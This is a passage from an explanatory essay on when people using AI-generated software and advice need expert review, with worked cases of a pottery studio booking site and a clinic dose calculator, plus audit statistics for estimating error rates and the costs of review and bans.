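The owner of a pottery studio wants a website where customers can book classes. She knows how her classes work, so she can test whether the site accepts a thirteenth booking for a class of twelve or charges the right price. These tests are worth doing, but they don't cover the most serious mistakes, such as a security flaw that lets someone copy her customer list. She couldn't undo that, and nearly all the live vibe-coded applications in the security audit had flaws an attacker could exploit.

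She can run a few security checks herself if an expert has written them down. For example, she can log in as one customer and try to open another customer's booking by changing the number in the web address. If the booking opens, the site has a form of broken access control, the most common kind of flaw in that audit. If it doesn't, other routes to the same data may still be unprotected.

Standard security instructions would also help, since they roughly halved the number of flaws in Andročec's experiment. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends tools that check every ready-made package an AI adds to a program, and a release process that stops if a package has a known vulnerability. But these tools look for known flaws in other people's code, so they wouldn't detect that the user's own login page never checks the password.

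She therefore needs a security specialist to review the site before launch and whenever she changes logins, permissions or how it stores data. Skipping the review could also lead to legal trouble, which Lawfare warns may result from the poor security and weak quality control of vibe-coded software.

If she can't afford a specialist, she can build a simpler site. An established booking company could handle accounts and payments, and her own site would only show photographs and class times. The worst likely error would then be a wrong timetable, which she could see and correct herself. She could still build the full version with invented customer data to find out whether it is worth paying someone to make it safe.

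### A clinic's dose calculator

A nurse at a small clinic has an AI write a calculator that works out children's doses from their weight. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kg needs 300 mg. If someone enters the child's weight in pounds, about 44, and the program treats it as kilograms, the result will be 660 mg. If the program has no upper limit, the result for an 80 kg teenager will be 1,200 mg of a drug whose maximum dose might be 1,000 mg.

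The nurse knows about doses and could well catch both mistakes. She is less likely to think of software faults, such as a form that keeps the previous patient's weight on the screen. If she reloads the page between test patients, she will never see that fault. A programmer might find it but miss a wrong dose.

The clinic therefore needs both kinds of expert. A pharmacist should work out the right doses for a set of test patients before seeing the calculator's answers. The set should include the lightest babies, the heaviest teenagers and children whose weight is exactly at a cut-off. The pharmacist should go first because the trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to physicians showed that clinical training alone doesn't protect people from wrong advice. A software engineer should review the code. The clinic should also watch nurses use the calculator on practice cases, since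 Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before deployment.

A non-expert who needs to repeat a calculation many times, such as a dose calculation, should generally ask the AI for a program that an expert can check once. The program will give the same answer to the same inputs every time, so one thorough review can cover thousands of uses. A chatbot may work out each dose differently, so someone would have to check every answer.

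Anthropic's rules don't fit this case well. They require a qualified person to review a recommendation about a patient's dose, but not a model's use of a fixed formula that involves no judgment about the individual. The calculator probably falls under that exemption, although one wrong number in its code could affect every child at the clinic. The rules are stricter for machines that give drugs directly, where the equipment or a separate controller must enforce a safe dose limit whatever the model's output. The clinic could apply this idea by programming the calculator not to display any dose above a maximum the pharmacist has set.

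If the clinic can't get a pharmacist and an engineer, it should keep using published dose tables. Staff already have a method that works, so the argument that an imperfect AI is better than no help doesn't apply.

### Measuring an error rate by audit

An organisation that uses AI for hundreds of similar tasks can measure its own error rate instead of relying on published studies. It needs to record the outputs that staff use and have experts check a random sample of them. Staff shouldn't choose the sample, because they may leave out work they are unsure of. The organisation should also decide beforehand what counts as an error.

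Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty. If a share *p* of all outputs are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 audits with no errors, an organisation can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 10%. It needs 300 clean audits to support a claim of under 1%, and 3,000 for under 0.1%. One error in 300 audits raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. These limits hold only if the organisation fixes the sample size in advance. If it audits until it gets 300 clean outputs in a row and ignores everything before them, the result will look better than it should.

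The calculation also assumes that the experts catch every error. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). The graders of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors. With auditors like them, 300 clean audits would support a claim that the error rate is under 2.3%, and the organisation would need about 680 to support a claim of under 1%. It can estimate *d* by slipping outputs with known errors into the sample and counting how many the auditors find.

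A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one kind of work. If 5% of a company's orders go overseas and the AI gets the tax wrong on a fifth of those, these errors affect only 1% of all orders. A random sample of 300 orders would contain about 15 overseas orders and perhaps three of these errors. If such errors are expensive, the company should audit overseas orders separately. It should also draw new samples when it changes the model or the instructions, because the old ones came from a system it no longer uses.

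The outputs also have to be separate attempts. If one script processes 300 similar invoices, checking every result tests the same code 300 times and shows little about the next script the AI writes.

Audits are most useful for frequent tasks in which each error does limited harm. They can't justify leaving a dangerous task unchecked. If a wrong output does 10,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI is worth using only if its error rate is below about 0.01%, and showing that would require auditing about 30,000 outputs without finding an error. Audits also measure the error rate but prevent only the errors that auditors catch before an output is used.

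An audit is more informative if the experts also judge work that staff did without AI, and aren't told which work is which. For example, a company that finds a 4% error rate with the tool has less reason to stop using it if its staff made mistakes 7% of the time without it.

### The cost of review and the cost of bans

The obvious objection to expert review is its price. If a review costs *k*, the AI's outputs are wrong with probability *p*, and the expert catches a share *d* of the errors, the review pays for itself when an error would cost more than

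$$\frac{k}{p\,d}$$

Suppose a review costs £50, 5% of outputs are wrong, and the expert catches 44% of the errors. The review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about £2,300. Errors in many emails, charts and private scripts would cost far less, while a leaked customer database could easily cost more. As models improve and the error rate falls, fewer outputs will justify a review, unless people also give the models jobs in which mistakes cost more.

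Experts may also be unable to keep up. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026), a report on a survey of security chiefs, describes AI as writing software faster than people can review it. About a third of those surveyed still relied on manual review before launch. An organisation in this position can save its experts' time by having them write shared instructions and tests, audit a sample of routine work, and individually review only the riskiest outputs.

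People who review large amounts of mostly correct work may also get tired or stop paying attention. With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 44%, a reviewer would catch one error in about every 230 outputs, and might start to approve work without reading it. Reminding people about automation bias, as the EU's rules provide for, probably isn't enough, since Virk and Liu's participants had a warning on every task and still missed most of the flaws. Shorter review sessions may help, and managers could at least plant errors to find out when a reviewer has stopped catching mistakes.

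Banning unsupervised use altogether can lead employees to hide it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that employees often turn to unauthorised tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs, or because policies are unclear or too restrictive. Employers can't audit work they don't know about. They would do better to keep a short list of uses that always need review and allow the rest.

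Bans do the most harm to people who have no expert to ask. For example, a tenant who gets an eviction notice may not be able to find a lawyer. The tenant could lose their home because of a mistake, so the four questions point to expert review. But an AI that explains the notice and helps organise the evidence may be much better than going to court unprepared. The tenant can confirm the hearing date with the court and look up every case the AI cites, but can't easily check whether the AI has missed a good defence.

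A legal aid office with two lawyers could use AI to explain standard notices to everyone, and reserve the lawyers' time for tenants who might lose their homes. Both companies' policies bar the office from offering a chatbot that gives tenants individual legal advice without a lawyer's involvement, but OpenAI's current wording seems to let tenants ask ChatGPT the same questions at home without a lawyer.
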